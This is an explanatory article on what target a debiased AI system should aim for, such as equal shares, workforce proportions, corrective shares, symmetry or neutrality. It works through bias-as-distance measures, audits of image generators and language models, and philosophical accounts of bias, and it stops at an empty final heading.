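# What a debiased system should show: equal shares, real proportions, symmetry and neutrality as targets for fairness interventions

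## What debiasing is and why it needs a target

Debiasing means changing a system's data, internals, prompts or outputs to reduce a measured bias. Engineers debias image generators, chatbots, search engines and recruiting tools, usually because the system shows or favours some groups of people more than others. They need some idea of what the system would produce without the bias, and people disagree about that.

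Suppose a user asks an image generator for a hundred pictures of "a software developer" without specifying a gender. A realistic picture of a person usually shows a gender even when the English request leaves it out, so something in the system has to determine it. Should fifty of the pictures show women? Should the number match the share of women among working developers, and if so, in which country? Or should it match the share there would be if nobody had ever steered girls away from computing? A prompt like this one, which names a role but no group, is called underspecified.

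Any description of reasonable length leaves out most of what a picture must contain, from the lighting to the food on a breakfast table, as Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. Many of these gaps are harmless, but some may not be. Given "a boss addressing workers", a generator might well draw a man, because models tend to fall back on correlations in their training data when the prompt leaves a detail open. Hutchinson and his co-authors propose two responses. The generator can keep the picture as vague as the words, with a stick figure or a figure seen from behind, or it can return a varied set of pictures that spans the possible readings. A stick figure avoids the question of shares but is little use to someone who wanted a photograph. With a varied set, someone must still decide which possibilities to include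 and how often each should appear.

In many products, a language model expands the user's request before it reaches the image model, and fills in details the user left open. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) records a case in which "a cab driver", with no gender specified, became an experienced driver with golden light on "his weathered face". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the same step to make groups of people more diverse. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on an earlier image generator, describes how ChatGPT rewrote vague requests for this purpose. OpenAI called this a conscious choice and conceded that the result might not match the population of any specific culture or region. The rewriting also sometimes mistakenly added people to scenes or gave human features to things that were not human. Three years later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has no passage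 on demographic representation. The omission is not evidence about how the newer system behaves, but readers cannot learn from the card what mix of people the company is aiming for, if any.

### Where the question arises

The question of what target to aim for comes up in three places, the oldest of which is the way language systems represent words. These systems store each word as a long list of numbers, its vector, which a program works out from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. If the text mostly speaks of programmers as men, the vector for "programmer" ends up closer to "he" than to "she", although nobody wrote that down as a rule. Image generators inherit the problem through the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers before the image is generated. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image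 Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes how names of professions come to act as stand-ins for a gender or a race. One remedy is to find the direction in which gender varies among the vectors and remove that component from the profession words. Its built-in target is that a profession should carry no gender association. Someone who thought the vectors should reflect the labour market as it is would call the same operation a distortion.

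There are also the people a generator depicts or describes, such as the hundred developers or the nurse in a chatbot's story, and the real people a system ranks or selects from a pool. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) presents a method that reorders candidates until the results contain "desired proportions" of groups defined by traits such as gender or age. LinkedIn used the method in its recruiting search. The method takes the proportions as an input, and the paper leaves the social question of how to choose them to future research.

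Smith and colleagues group methods for debiasing image generators by where they act. Some add words to the prompt ("female doctor"), some retrain part of the model, some adjust the numbers the text encoder produces, and some steer the image as it forms from random noise. All of these can push the output towards a chosen mix of people, but none determines what that mix should be. In principle, a method that can steer towards 50 per cent women can also steer towards 20 per cent.

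### Why less bias is not a target

Even asking only that bias go down requires a target, because the target determines whether a change reduces bias. Suppose the generator draws 95 men and 5 women, and an engineer raises the number of women step by step. If the target is equal numbers, every step up to 50 women reduces the bias. If the target is to match a workforce that is 20% women, every step past 20 increases the bias, since bias is then the distance from that figure.

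*Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the world as it is with the world as it should be. Most statistical measures of a model's bias treat the recorded outcomes as correct, so they cannot detect anything wrong with the outcomes themselves. Judging the outcomes requires a view of how things ought to be, and debiasing a dataset can then amount to adding a second bias that somebody has chosen and considers good. Whether a model should be debiased also depends on its purpose. A model that advises a bank should not reproduce the bank's prejudices, but a model that forecasts the bank's decisions should, because its forecasts will otherwise be wrong.

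The reference distribution is the set of group shares that a system's output is compared with to measure bias. The normative target is the result an intervention aims for because someone judges that the system ought to produce it. The two often coincide, but a researcher can measure an image generator against labour statistics and still want it to show equal numbers of each group. Smith and colleagues found that the targets in the literature on image generators are "largely undefended", even though treating equal shares or real-world shares as fair is a claim about values.

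Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target. Their tool rewrites a prompt to meet that target, which may be equal shares, the statistics of a country or of the world, or proportions the user makes up. A user can also ask for "demographically neutral" pictures, but the tool still needs numbers for this, and it defaults to equal shares across six skin tones unless the user supplies others. It uses the same default for "a smiling person", a category with no reliable population statistics.

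### Harm by depiction and harm by allocation

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of harm, using terms that go back to Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocational harm occurs when people in some groups unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. A skewed ranking of candidates can cause this harm by denying a particular person an interview. Representational harm affects what people come to believe about a group, and so the group's standing in society. An image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women is an example, even though it takes nothing directly from any particular person.

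A representational harm can lead to an allocational one, as when a system spreads racial stereotypes and lenders then turn applicants away because of them. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) counts the stereotype as a harm even if nobody is denied a loan. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) takes the same view and adds that representational harms are often upstream of allocational ones.

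What a debiased system should show is mostly a question about representational harm, while mathematical definitions of fairness typically deal with classification and decisions. An auditor can check a lender's system against who later repaid, but a picture of an imaginary software developer has no outcome to check it against. Binns (2017) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that treating like people alike does not apply when the complaint concerns how search results or word vectors portray a group, and that the goal might instead be equal representation. This seems slightly overstated, since a generator can still handle a request for a female developer worse than the same request for a male one. But no individual's claim settles how many of a hundred pictures of developers should show women.

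### What "representative" means

People who would rather not argue about fairness often ask for representative output, which is a less specific request than it seems. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word's history and find that its meanings include typical of a category, proportionate to a population, and inclusive of everyone in it.

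These senses conflict when applied to the developers. If most developers are men, the typical developer is a man, and a generator that draws the typical developer every time will draw a hundred men. Each picture is a reasonable example on its own, but the set shows stereotype exaggeration, meaning that groups are even more concentrated in "their" occupations than they are in reality. A proportionate set would include women at their share of the workforce. An inclusive set would show women in noticeable numbers, and perhaps also older developers and developers who use wheelchairs.

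The proportionate sense owes much to the statistician Anders Kiaer, who in 1895 proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could serve as an "approximate miniature" of the whole. Chasalow and Levy note that no miniature can be correct in every respect, so someone has to choose which respects matter. They illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent all of humanity, in which one delegate might stand for cattlemen, for Uruguayans or for men with red beards.

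The typical sense has a different weakness: people can mistake an ideal for a description. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. They wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, but also one with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of the nation.

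An accurate match to a population can be the wrong target. In the 1880s, American life insurers offered Black customers two-thirds of the benefit that white customers got for the same premium, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Activists replied that slavery had shaped these figures too much for them to represent a free future, and that equal treatment was a matter of right. Better data could in principle answer the first objection, but the second would hold even if the data were perfect. The second objection applies equally to a generator whose makers say that it merely reflects reality.

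### Covering every group or mirroring the population

The conflict between the inclusive and the proportionate sense is a practical one for people who build datasets. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) compare a sample that covers every relevant group to Noah's Ark, and a sample that mirrors the population to a model train set. To see what each is good for, they trained models to predict income, using samples from US census records of about 196,000 people in California. They trained one model on about 31,000 people, with each combination of age band, sex and race appearing at its true rate, and another on an equally large sample that favoured people with unusual combinations of traits.

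The miniature gave smaller average errors for Californians, while the coverage sample gave smaller disparities between white people, who made up 62 per cent of the records, and Native Americans, who made up less than 1 per cent. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied both models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of them. A second way of sampling for variety improved fairness much less, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that such methods can fail where a marginalised group does not stand out in the data. Income also has a correct value, whereas a picture of an invented developer does not, so the results cannot show which kind of sample a set of pictures should resemble.

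Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, suggest asking what and whom the data represent. Their example is a test set for a Portuguese hate speech detector. A random sample of online text would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, so a detector could score well on it and still fail elsewhere. The word "bicha", for example, is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. A community's size therefore does not determine how much of its text the test needs.

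### The candidate targets

Requiring that every group appear is weaker than requiring equal shares, since one woman among a hundred developers might be enough. A uniform target sets equal shares for the groups counted, which here means fifty women and fifty men. A population-matched target uses the shares found in a real population, such as a country's workforce in the occupation. A corrective target uses the shares that would exist without past or present injustice, or shares chosen to counteract it.

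Symmetry requires a system to treat cases alike when they are alike in the relevant respects, so changing only the group in a request should not change the treatment. It doesn't specify what share of the output each group should have. One version, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity, requires a generator to draw every group equally well. A generator could meet that standard and still draw 95 men whenever the user doesn't specify gender.

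Neutrality is the aim of not favouring any side of a contested matter. It can apply to the designers' intentions, the procedure they follow or the effect of the system's output, and a system can be neutral in one of these ways but not in others.

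## How the choice of reference decides what counts as bias

The measured amount of bias depends on the reference distribution, so Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, include the reference in their definition. They define social bias as the divergence between the associations observed in a system, which link a concept to several social groups, and a set of reference associations. In their example, a translation system that exactly reproduces the patterns in its training data has no bias relative to that data, but it may have considerable bias relative to the society that the data misrepresents. They object that most earlier measures treated bias as absolute.

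### Bias as a distance

To apply the definition, a researcher names a concept such as "software developer", lists the groups to compare, and supplies a reference p0, which holds the share each group would have if there were no bias. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Measure how strongly the system associates the concept with each group. This gives one non-negative number per group.
2. Divide each number by their total. The results, p, are shares that add up to 1.
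3. Compute the distance D(p, p0) between the observed shares and the reference shares.

Step 1 depends on the material. For a body of text, Bommasani and Liang count the three-sentence passages that mention the profession together with words for one group and no other. For word vectors, they measure how closely the profession's vector aligns with the average vector for a group's words. For an image generator, someone could count the women and men in the pictures.

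Their default distance is the sum of the absolute differences:

D(p, p0) = Σ |pᵢ − p0ᵢ|

With two groups, this measure is always twice the gap for either one, because any share that women lose goes to men. The straight-line distance is also a multiple of that gap in this case. Switching to it left their results practically unchanged, and the choice of reference matters far more than the choice of distance measure.

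Since at least 1972, researchers had been measuring bias more simply, by subtracting one group's association from the other's. Suppose a text links "scientist" to men x times and to women y times, with x larger. The older measure of bias is x − y. Under the newer definition, the observed shares are x/(x + y) and y/(x + y). If the reference is one half each, men's share is (x − y)/(2(x + y)) above it and women's share is the same amount below it. These gaps add up to a distance of (x − y)/(x + y), which is the old difference divided by the total number of mentions. With 80 mentions of men and 20 of women, the difference is 60 and the distance is 0.60. Anyone who reports the difference between two groups as the bias has therefore taken equal shares as the reference, whether or not they meant to.

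### A worked example

Women made up 20% of software developers in the US in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of the workers that language models invent, uses the bureau's statistics as its baseline. Suppose a system asked for software developers shows women 35% of the time. Compared with the workforce, it over-represents women by 15 points, and the distance, summed over women and men, is |0.35 − 0.20| + |0.65 − 0.80| = 0.30. Compared with equal shares, it under-represents women by 15 points, and the distance is |0.35 − 0.50| + |0.65 − 0.50| = 0.30. The measured bias is the same, but correcting it means showing fewer women under the first reference and more under the second. A report that gives only the distance does not show which correction is needed.

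| Women shown | Distance from the workforce (20% women) | Distance from equal shares (50% women) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 35% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If engineers now raise the share of women to 50%, the distance from equal shares falls to 0 and the distance from the workforce doubles to 0.60. Using correct arithmetic, the engineers could claim to have eliminated the bias, while a critic with the labour statistics could claim that they had doubled it.

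Between 20% and 50%, the two distances always add up to 0.60, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. Outside that range, moving toward one reference also means moving toward the other. A system that shows 5% women gets closer to both as its share rises to 20%, and one that shows 65% gets closer to both as its share falls to 50%. Stereotype exaggeration therefore counts as bias by either reference, and engineers can start reducing it before they decide which reference is right. They only need to decide that to know where to stop.

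### Language models scored against two references

*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) reports an early test with both references. It covers ten English, French and Norwegian language models that fill in a blank in a sentence. These models are very small and old by present standards, so their scores are useful mainly as an illustration of the method.

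Each test sentence combined an occupation with one of 28 gendered expressions, such as "the aunt" or "the boys". Touileb and her co-authors hid the gendered expression and recorded the probability the model assigned to it. They averaged these probabilities over many sentences to get a split between men and women for each occupation. The occupations came from official statistics, with 235 for France, 314 for the United States, 2,415 for Norway and 3,325 for the United Kingdom.

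They then scored each model twice. The normative score is the percentage of occupations that the model splits roughly evenly, with each gender between 45% and 55%. For the descriptive score, they used the official statistics to class each occupation as female-dominated, male-dominated or balanced, and counted how often the model's split fell into the same class. They call both "bias scores", which is a little confusing because a higher score means more agreement with the reference, and so less bias.

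| Model | Country of the statistics | Agreement with equal shares (%) | Agreement with the statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT | France | 10.46 | 34.10 |
| BARThez | France | 6.45 | 37.08 |
| NB-BERT, base | Norway | 18.55 | 36.50 |
| NB-BERT, large | Norway | 11.35 | 40.90 |
| NorBERT2 | Norway | 3.17 | 34.67 |
| BERT, base | United States | 17.25 | 43.29 |
| BERT, large | United States | 12.46 | 48.88 |
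| RoBERTa, base | United States | 0.15 | 42.81 |

The ranking of the two French models reverses when the reference changes. CamemBERT matches equal shares more often than BARThez does, but BARThez matches the French statistics more often. The ranking also reverses between the base and large versions of BERT and of NB-BERT, because the larger model in each pair is further from equality and closer to the statistics. Not every ranking depends on the reference, since NorBERT2 came last among the four Norwegian models on both scores.

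The French result is fragile, since a gap of three points on 235 occupations is only about seven jobs. A model can also earn a descriptive score without distinguishing between occupations. Neither French model classified any female-dominated or balanced occupation correctly, so their descriptive scores came entirely from male-dominated jobs. RoBERTa was right only about female-dominated jobs, as one would expect from a model that gives women the majority in every occupation. Such a model's score equals the share of female-dominated occupations on the list. On the American list, this was enough to bring RoBERTa within half a point of the base version of BERT. Its score was lower on the British list, at 34.56, presumably because fewer of the occupations there are female-dominated.

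Sorting occupations into three classes can hide large differences between a model and the reference statistics. A model that made midwives 56% women would count as agreeing with British statistics that put them above 98%. Measuring the distance between the model and the statistics instead would reveal such differences. A model that only ever linked bricklaying with women would be almost 2 away from the British figures, and 2 is the largest distance possible.

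Findings can also reverse because a measure is flawed. Bommasani and Liang re-examined eight attempts to debias word vectors, each of which had reduced bias on the measure its designers used. On Bommasani and Liang's measure, bias fell in one case, stayed the same in one and rose in six. Six of the eight attempts had targeted a measure that, in the simplest case, adds a word's associations with men and women instead of subtracting one from the other. People can settle that kind of disagreement with better mathematics, but not a disagreement over whether a fifth or a half of the software developers should be women.

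### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in what they describe as an older, more neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh may have an accurate model of driving in that city that is biased as a model of driving in the United States.

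Danks and London use figures for occupations to distinguish statistical bias from moral bias. Women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both occupations are statistically biased relative to the general population. Establishing a moral bias requires a moral standard and facts about how the imbalance arose, though people often take the deviation itself as a sign of something morally wrong. They suggest that the low number of women in aerospace engineering may be better evidence of discrimination than the low number of men in speech pathology, because employers have a history of discriminating against women. They leave open the possibility that something unfair also keeps men out of speech pathology.

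A large deviation from a statistical standard can be harmless. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) describes supervising an exam for the last alphabetical section of a huge mathematics course. Of the roughly 80 students whose surnames began with Z, all but one were Asian. The room had the same lighting and desks as every other room, so the sorting harmed nobody. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards also used alphabetical order to assign children to online classes, then ran short of teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the great majority of the children with surnames in Z were Chinese-Canadian. Both groups were heavily skewed relative to the student population, but only the school boards' sorting deprived anyone of something they were owed.

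Sometimes a system can meet one standard only by failing another. For example, an algorithm that helps allocate healthcare will affect who is healthy in future, and its designers may not want to preserve the present pattern. Danks and London point out that the designers might deliberately train it on data showing the distribution they want, which makes it biased by a statistical standard so that it will be unbiased by a moral one. The same conflict arises when the law or morality forbids a system to use a trait that carries useful information, such as gender, because ignoring the trait produces statistical errors. Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" has a clear meaning in such cases, because the word suggests a goal that no system can reach.

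They conclude that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative unless the accuser also gives the standard, the size of the deviation from it, and whether the deviation is objectionable all things considered. Anyone can check the claim that the hypothetical system shows 15 percentage points more women than the US workforce of 2023, but not the claim that it is simply "biased".

### Whether any reference will do

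Bias is measured relative to a reference, p0, but the formula does not determine which reference is better. Bommasani and Liang count it as an advantage that people with different values can each supply their own p0. Someone could therefore supply 95% men, and a generator that draws 95 men in a hundred would have a measured bias of zero.

The amount of bias measured in a system depends on the chosen reference, but that doesn't make every reference a worthwhile target. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. As Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias*, the norm has to be genuine. It may be moral, such as treating people with respect, or concern knowledge, such as believing what the evidence supports.

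"Systematic" excludes random errors. In a review of the book, Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a criminal court, which is supposed to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that sometimes fails because of faulty evidence need not be biased, but a judge who assumes that defendants of a particular race are probably guilty is. Likewise, a generator that chose each developer's gender by a fair coin toss would seldom produce exactly 50 women in a hundred pictures. A typical set would be about 4 points off, for a distance of about 0.08, even though nothing in the system favoured either gender. An auditor therefore needs enough pictures to distinguish a tendency from chance.

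The requirement that the norm be genuine rules out the 95% reference unless its proponent can explain why pictures of developers ought to match it. Without such a reason, a bias score of zero shows only that the output matches the chosen number. Advocates of workforce shares can appeal to accuracy, and advocates of equal shares can appeal to the equal standing of women and men. They may be wrong about which norm applies to a picture of a developer, but their disagreement is substantive.

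In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses this to explain why accusations of bias so often draw a countercharge. Someone who thinks the workforce sets the norm will see a colleague who insists on 50% women as biased towards women, and the colleague will see them as biased towards men. Neither can easily treat the disagreement as a matter of taste. Kelly compares a religious student who believes the doctrines of his own faith but won't call people with incompatible beliefs mistaken, an attitude he describes as "rationally unstable". An engineer who defends 50% as the right share but adds that 20% would have been just as right is in a similar position. The engineer could argue that the norm only sets limits, perhaps a minimum for each group, and that both figures fall within them, but this is also a claim about what the norm is and needs defending too.

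The norm can change with the role. In one of Kelly's examples, a woman who is convinced of a defendant's guilt before the trial is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Different norms might likewise apply to pictures of developers in a report on the state of the profession and in a brochure for schoolchildren. The right reference therefore depends on the use, not on who is measuring.

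Some references are plainly wrong for some concepts. Bommasani and Liang tested their measure on English Wikipedia with equal shares as the reference, scoring words from −0.5 (linked only to men) to 0.5 (linked only to women). Based on human readers' judgements, "carpenter" and "businessman" both scored −0.5. They included "businessman" to check that the measure detects an obvious association, and it does. Someone might reasonably want more women among Wikipedia's carpenters, but nobody should want half of its businessmen to be women. Equal shares therefore make sense as a target only for "carpenter", even though both words get the same score against that reference.

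The word "librarian" leaned male in Wikipedia, although most American librarians are women. Bommasani and Liang think this is justifiable because Wikipedia mostly discusses people in high posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, which men have historically held. Wikipedia's librarians are skewed toward men compared with an equal split, more so compared with working librarians, and perhaps not at all compared with the people who have held those high posts. A reader who wants to know whether Wikipedia neglects women has to decide which comparison is relevant.

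A reference can also be useful without being anyone's ideal. Bommasani and Liang compared GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with its own training data to see where bias enters the model. Gender associations were stronger in the model's internal representations than in the data, but slightly weaker in 250,000 samples of text that the model wrote. This comparison works whether or not the training data is fair. The data would become a normative target only if someone argued that the model should reproduce it.

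Kelly's account does not identify which norms are genuine, so defenders of equal shares and defenders of workforce shares could both accept it and still disagree. Finding a departure from a genuine norm also does not always settle what to do. Public Discourse describes a basketball referee whose family will die unless he fixes a game. If he fixes it, his refereeing is biased in the full, critical sense, but he is still right to do it. Similarly, a generator might depart from a norm of accuracy to meet another norm that matters more in the circumstances. People can defend such a departure while acknowledging that it is one.

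### Systematic mistakes that are not biases

Several critics think Kelly's account covers too much. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists systematic departures from norms that hardly anyone would call biases. Two of the examples are Kelly's own, a person who always mispronounces certain words and one who makes the same mistake every time in long division. The reviewer adds people who regularly commit a particular logical fallacy, such as concluding "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet".

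Another of the reviewer's examples is a basketball referee. When a defender slides sideways into the path of the player with the ball, the defender commits the foul, but this referee always calls it against the player with the ball, equally often for both teams. On Kelly's account he is biased because he departs systematically from the rules, but the reviewer's intuition is that he is merely incompetent. One could answer that he is biased in favour of defenders, though not in favour of either team. Whether there is a bias then depends on which groups one compares, which is why the formula needs a list of groups.

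Kelly replies that he is not trying to give a definition that fits every use of the word "bias". He offers what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a messy everyday concept with a clearer one for theoretical work, even if the new concept "departs at the margins from ordinary usage". The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that counting every habitual logical error as biased reasoning departs from ordinary usage well beyond the margins. Kelly could answer that the rules of logic are mere standards of correctness, like the standard that a weighted coin fails to meet, so breaking them is a bias only in a harmless sense. But people criticise invalid arguments, and for Kelly such criticism is what separates the critical sense of "bias" from the harmless one.

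The reviewer seems to be right that a systematic departure from a norm isn't enough to count as bias. An image generator that gave everybody six fingers would be making a systematic error, but it would be odd to call that a bias. If it gave six fingers mostly to people with dark skin, the complaint of bias would make sense, which fits Kelly's observation that many biases break symmetry by treating like cases differently. The objection is much weaker against Bommasani and Liang, who define only social bias. Their definition concerns associations with social groups, so it already excludes mistakes in long division.

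### Whether "bias" can be a neutral word

Other counterexamples are apparent biases that don't depart from any genuine norm. Johnson gives the example of human vision, which relies on a built-in assumption that light comes from above. The image on the retina is compatible with many scenes, and the assumption selects one of them, usually correctly. Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony favour a functional account, on which a bias is whatever leads from evidence that leaves several possibilities open to one conclusion, whether the bias is good or bad. Similarly, in machine learning, an "inductive bias" is an assumption that a program needs in order to generalise from its examples to new cases.

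This account suits the underspecified prompt fairly well, since something in the generator must determine the gender. In the functional sense, every such generator must have a bias, even one that produces each gender equally often. Johnson accepts that the account needs a further theory to determine which bias would be good, and looks to norms of the kind Kelly describes.

Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from a non-pejorative one, and the word's history gives the non-pejorative sense some support. As Kelly recounts in an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the word came into English in the 1500s, and its modern uses go back to lawn bowling, where makers weighted one side of the ball so that it would curve. Antony (2022) likewise holds that a bias is basically just a bent or tendency, and that there is nothing wrong with a coin that lands on one side more often. Even here,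 people compare the ball's path with a straight one and the coin with a fair one. Nobody disputes those standards, but there is no such undisputed standard for a set of pictures of developers.

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing a pejorative from a non-pejorative sense of "bias" does not rescue Kelly's account from the counterexamples, and doubts that the non-pejorative sense exists. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that all non-evaluative uses of the word are misuses. Statisticians and computer scientists use the word neutrally every day, and it is hard to believe that they are all misusing it. But they are writing for colleagues who know the technical meaning. When a company or a newspaper reports that an image generator is biased, most readers will take it as a criticism.

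If Berker is right, a researcher who computes 0.30 for the software developers should call the result a distance from workforce shares, or from equal shares, and keep the word "bias" for when they are prepared to defend the reference as a norm. This would be sensible even if Berker is wrong about the word. A researcher can publish both distances without taking a side, but an engineer who has to set the generator to a particular share of women must choose one.

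## Equal shares for every group

A uniform target, which gives each group an equal share, is most clearly appealing when a request says almost nothing about the person. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial image generators in January 2026 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", using each prompt 400 times per generator. A face classifier labelled 96% of the 3,200 people white. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71% of the time. OpenAI's generator drew a man in 99% of the pictures for "a human being", but a woman in 73% of those for "someone".

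The meaning of these words does not explain the results. Equal shares would remove the default, because no single group would appear whenever the user forgets to ask for another. They also require no statistics, which helps with requests such as "someone walking a dog", for which reliable figures by race may not exist.

### Equal standing and ignorance

People often conflate two arguments for equal shares. The moral argument is that if a generator draws a white person whenever the user names no race, it treats white people as the normal case and everyone else as a variation. Balestri connects this to Wolfe and Caliskan's earlier finding that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, tends to apply the plain label "person" to white and male faces and to mention race or gender for other people. If all groups have equal standing, the plain label should not be reserved for any of them.

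This argument would hold even if the designers knew the exact make-up of every occupation. Its weak point is that it assumes equal standing requires equal numbers. If one group is nine times the size of another and each gets half the pictures, the smaller group gets nine times as many pictures per member. Someone who thinks equality is owed to individuals could call that unequal. A defender of equal shares has to explain why groups matter as groups, perhaps by pointing to what viewers learn about a group from pictures of it.

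Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, are unusual in giving reasons for preferring equal shares to proportional ones. They write that equal representation "ensures uniform opportunity and neutralizes historical biases", and that it makes underrepresented groups visible. The first reason does not fit their stories, because invented characters have no opportunities to equalise. The second supports a corrective target, which might require more than an equal share. Visibility is the best of the three reasons, though it supports a minimum share for each group more directly than it supports equal shares.

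According to the argument from ignorance, each group should have the same odds because the user has given no information about the group. This relies on the principle of indifference in probability theory, under which each of n possibilities has probability 1/n if the evidence gives no reason to favour any of them. The principle rests on symmetry. If swapping the names of two groups leaves the evidence unchanged, it should also leave the odds unchanged, and this is true for every possible swap only if all the groups have equal odds.

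For most requests, swapping "women" and "men" does change the evidence. For example, 80% of American software developers are men, so a request for "a software developer" is not neutral evidence about gender. The argument works better for "someone", but there it changes little for gender, because about half of all people are women anyway. The principle also concerns what to believe, and a designer who knows that most developers are men can still have reasons to draw something else. The moral argument therefore still applies when statistics are available, although the argument from ignorance fails.

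### How engineers enforce equal shares

Shen and colleagues published one of the best-known methods, which retrains part of an image generator. In Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, the central component is a "distributional alignment loss", a penalty that shrinks as the output approaches a chosen mix of people. For gender, the method works as follows:

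1. The generator draws a batch of 24 pictures for one prompt.
2. A program finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probabilities that it shows a woman or a man.
3. The program draws 24 labels at random from the target, which for equal shares amounts to tossing a fair coin for each. It then pairs labels with pictures so that the pictures need to change as little as possible overall.
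4. It averages this pairing over all the ways the coins could have fallen. If a picture gets the same label at least 80% of the time, that label becomes the picture's goal.
5. Training adjusts the generator so that the classifier's verdicts move towards the goals. Further penalties discourage unrealistic faces and changes to the rest of the picture.

In symbols, the alignment penalty is

L = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ 0.8] · CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

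N is the number of pictures, h(xᵢ) is the classifier's probabilities for picture i, yᵢ is the picture's goal, and cᵢ is how often the pairing gave it that goal. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. CE, the cross-entropy, grows as the classifier gives the goal a lower probability.

Suppose a batch contains 20 pictures of men and 4 of women. Assigning each target gender by a fair coin flip gives about 12 women, so about eight of the pictures of men have to change. The pairing selects the ones that the classifier scores as least clearly male. Pictures close to the cut-off get no target, because their label depends too much on the coin flips.

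Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average gap between women's and men's shares fell from 0.67 to 0.23, so a typical split went from about 84–16 to about 62–38. With 60 pictures per occupation, a model equally likely to show a woman or a man in each picture would still produce an average gap of about 0.10 by chance, which means the remaining bias is smaller than the 0.23 gap suggests.

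Equalising some traits can change the shares of others. When Shen and colleagues equalised only race, the gender gap grew from 0.67 to 0.74. When they equalised race and gender together, the gender gap fell to 0.16, but the share of people classed as old (roughly 40 and over) dropped from 20% to 15%. They then added a target of 25% old people and reached 24.8%, which also shows that the method has no built-in preference for equal shares.

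The classifier is another limitation. When training changed the part of the generator that forms the image, the classifier and human viewers disagreed about the gender of some faces. In such cases, the numbers improve without the image changing as intended.

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) edits the numbers that encode the prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. Like the remedy for word vectors, it removes the components that separate the groups, but it then adds some random variation along them so that the faces do not all look androgynous. For two genders, its fairness score is twice the share of the rarer one. Over 100 professions, the score rose from 0.167 to 0.56, so the rarer gender's average share rose from about 8% to 28%. A similar score for five racial groups rose from 0.193 to 0.389.

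Fu and colleagues got a better gender score, 0.732, with a cruder method, naming women in half of the prompts and men in the other half. Adding "Please avoid gender bias" to the prompt, which sets no target number, produced a score of only 0.292.

Vague instructions can also overshoot. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) compared plain prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for diversity, using ten pictures for each. Google's Imagen 4 went from no women among ten software engineers to nine. xAI's Grok-2 went from none to ten, which left it as far from equal shares as before. Ten pictures are too few to measure a share precisely, but a swing from none to all is unlikely to be due to chance.

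*Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) describes a newer method that sets quotas. The user defines each group in a short sentence and says how many pictures in a batch should show it. As the images take shape, an algorithm repeatedly assigns each one to a group, choosing the assignment that fills the quotas with the least steering. The method accepts any proportions and needs no labelled pictures. In the paper's examples, steering only towards the quotas made every face frontal and centred, so d'Audiffret and colleagues added a second term to restore variety. A set of pictures can thus come closer to equal shares while becoming more uniform in other ways.

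### Exact splits and fair odds

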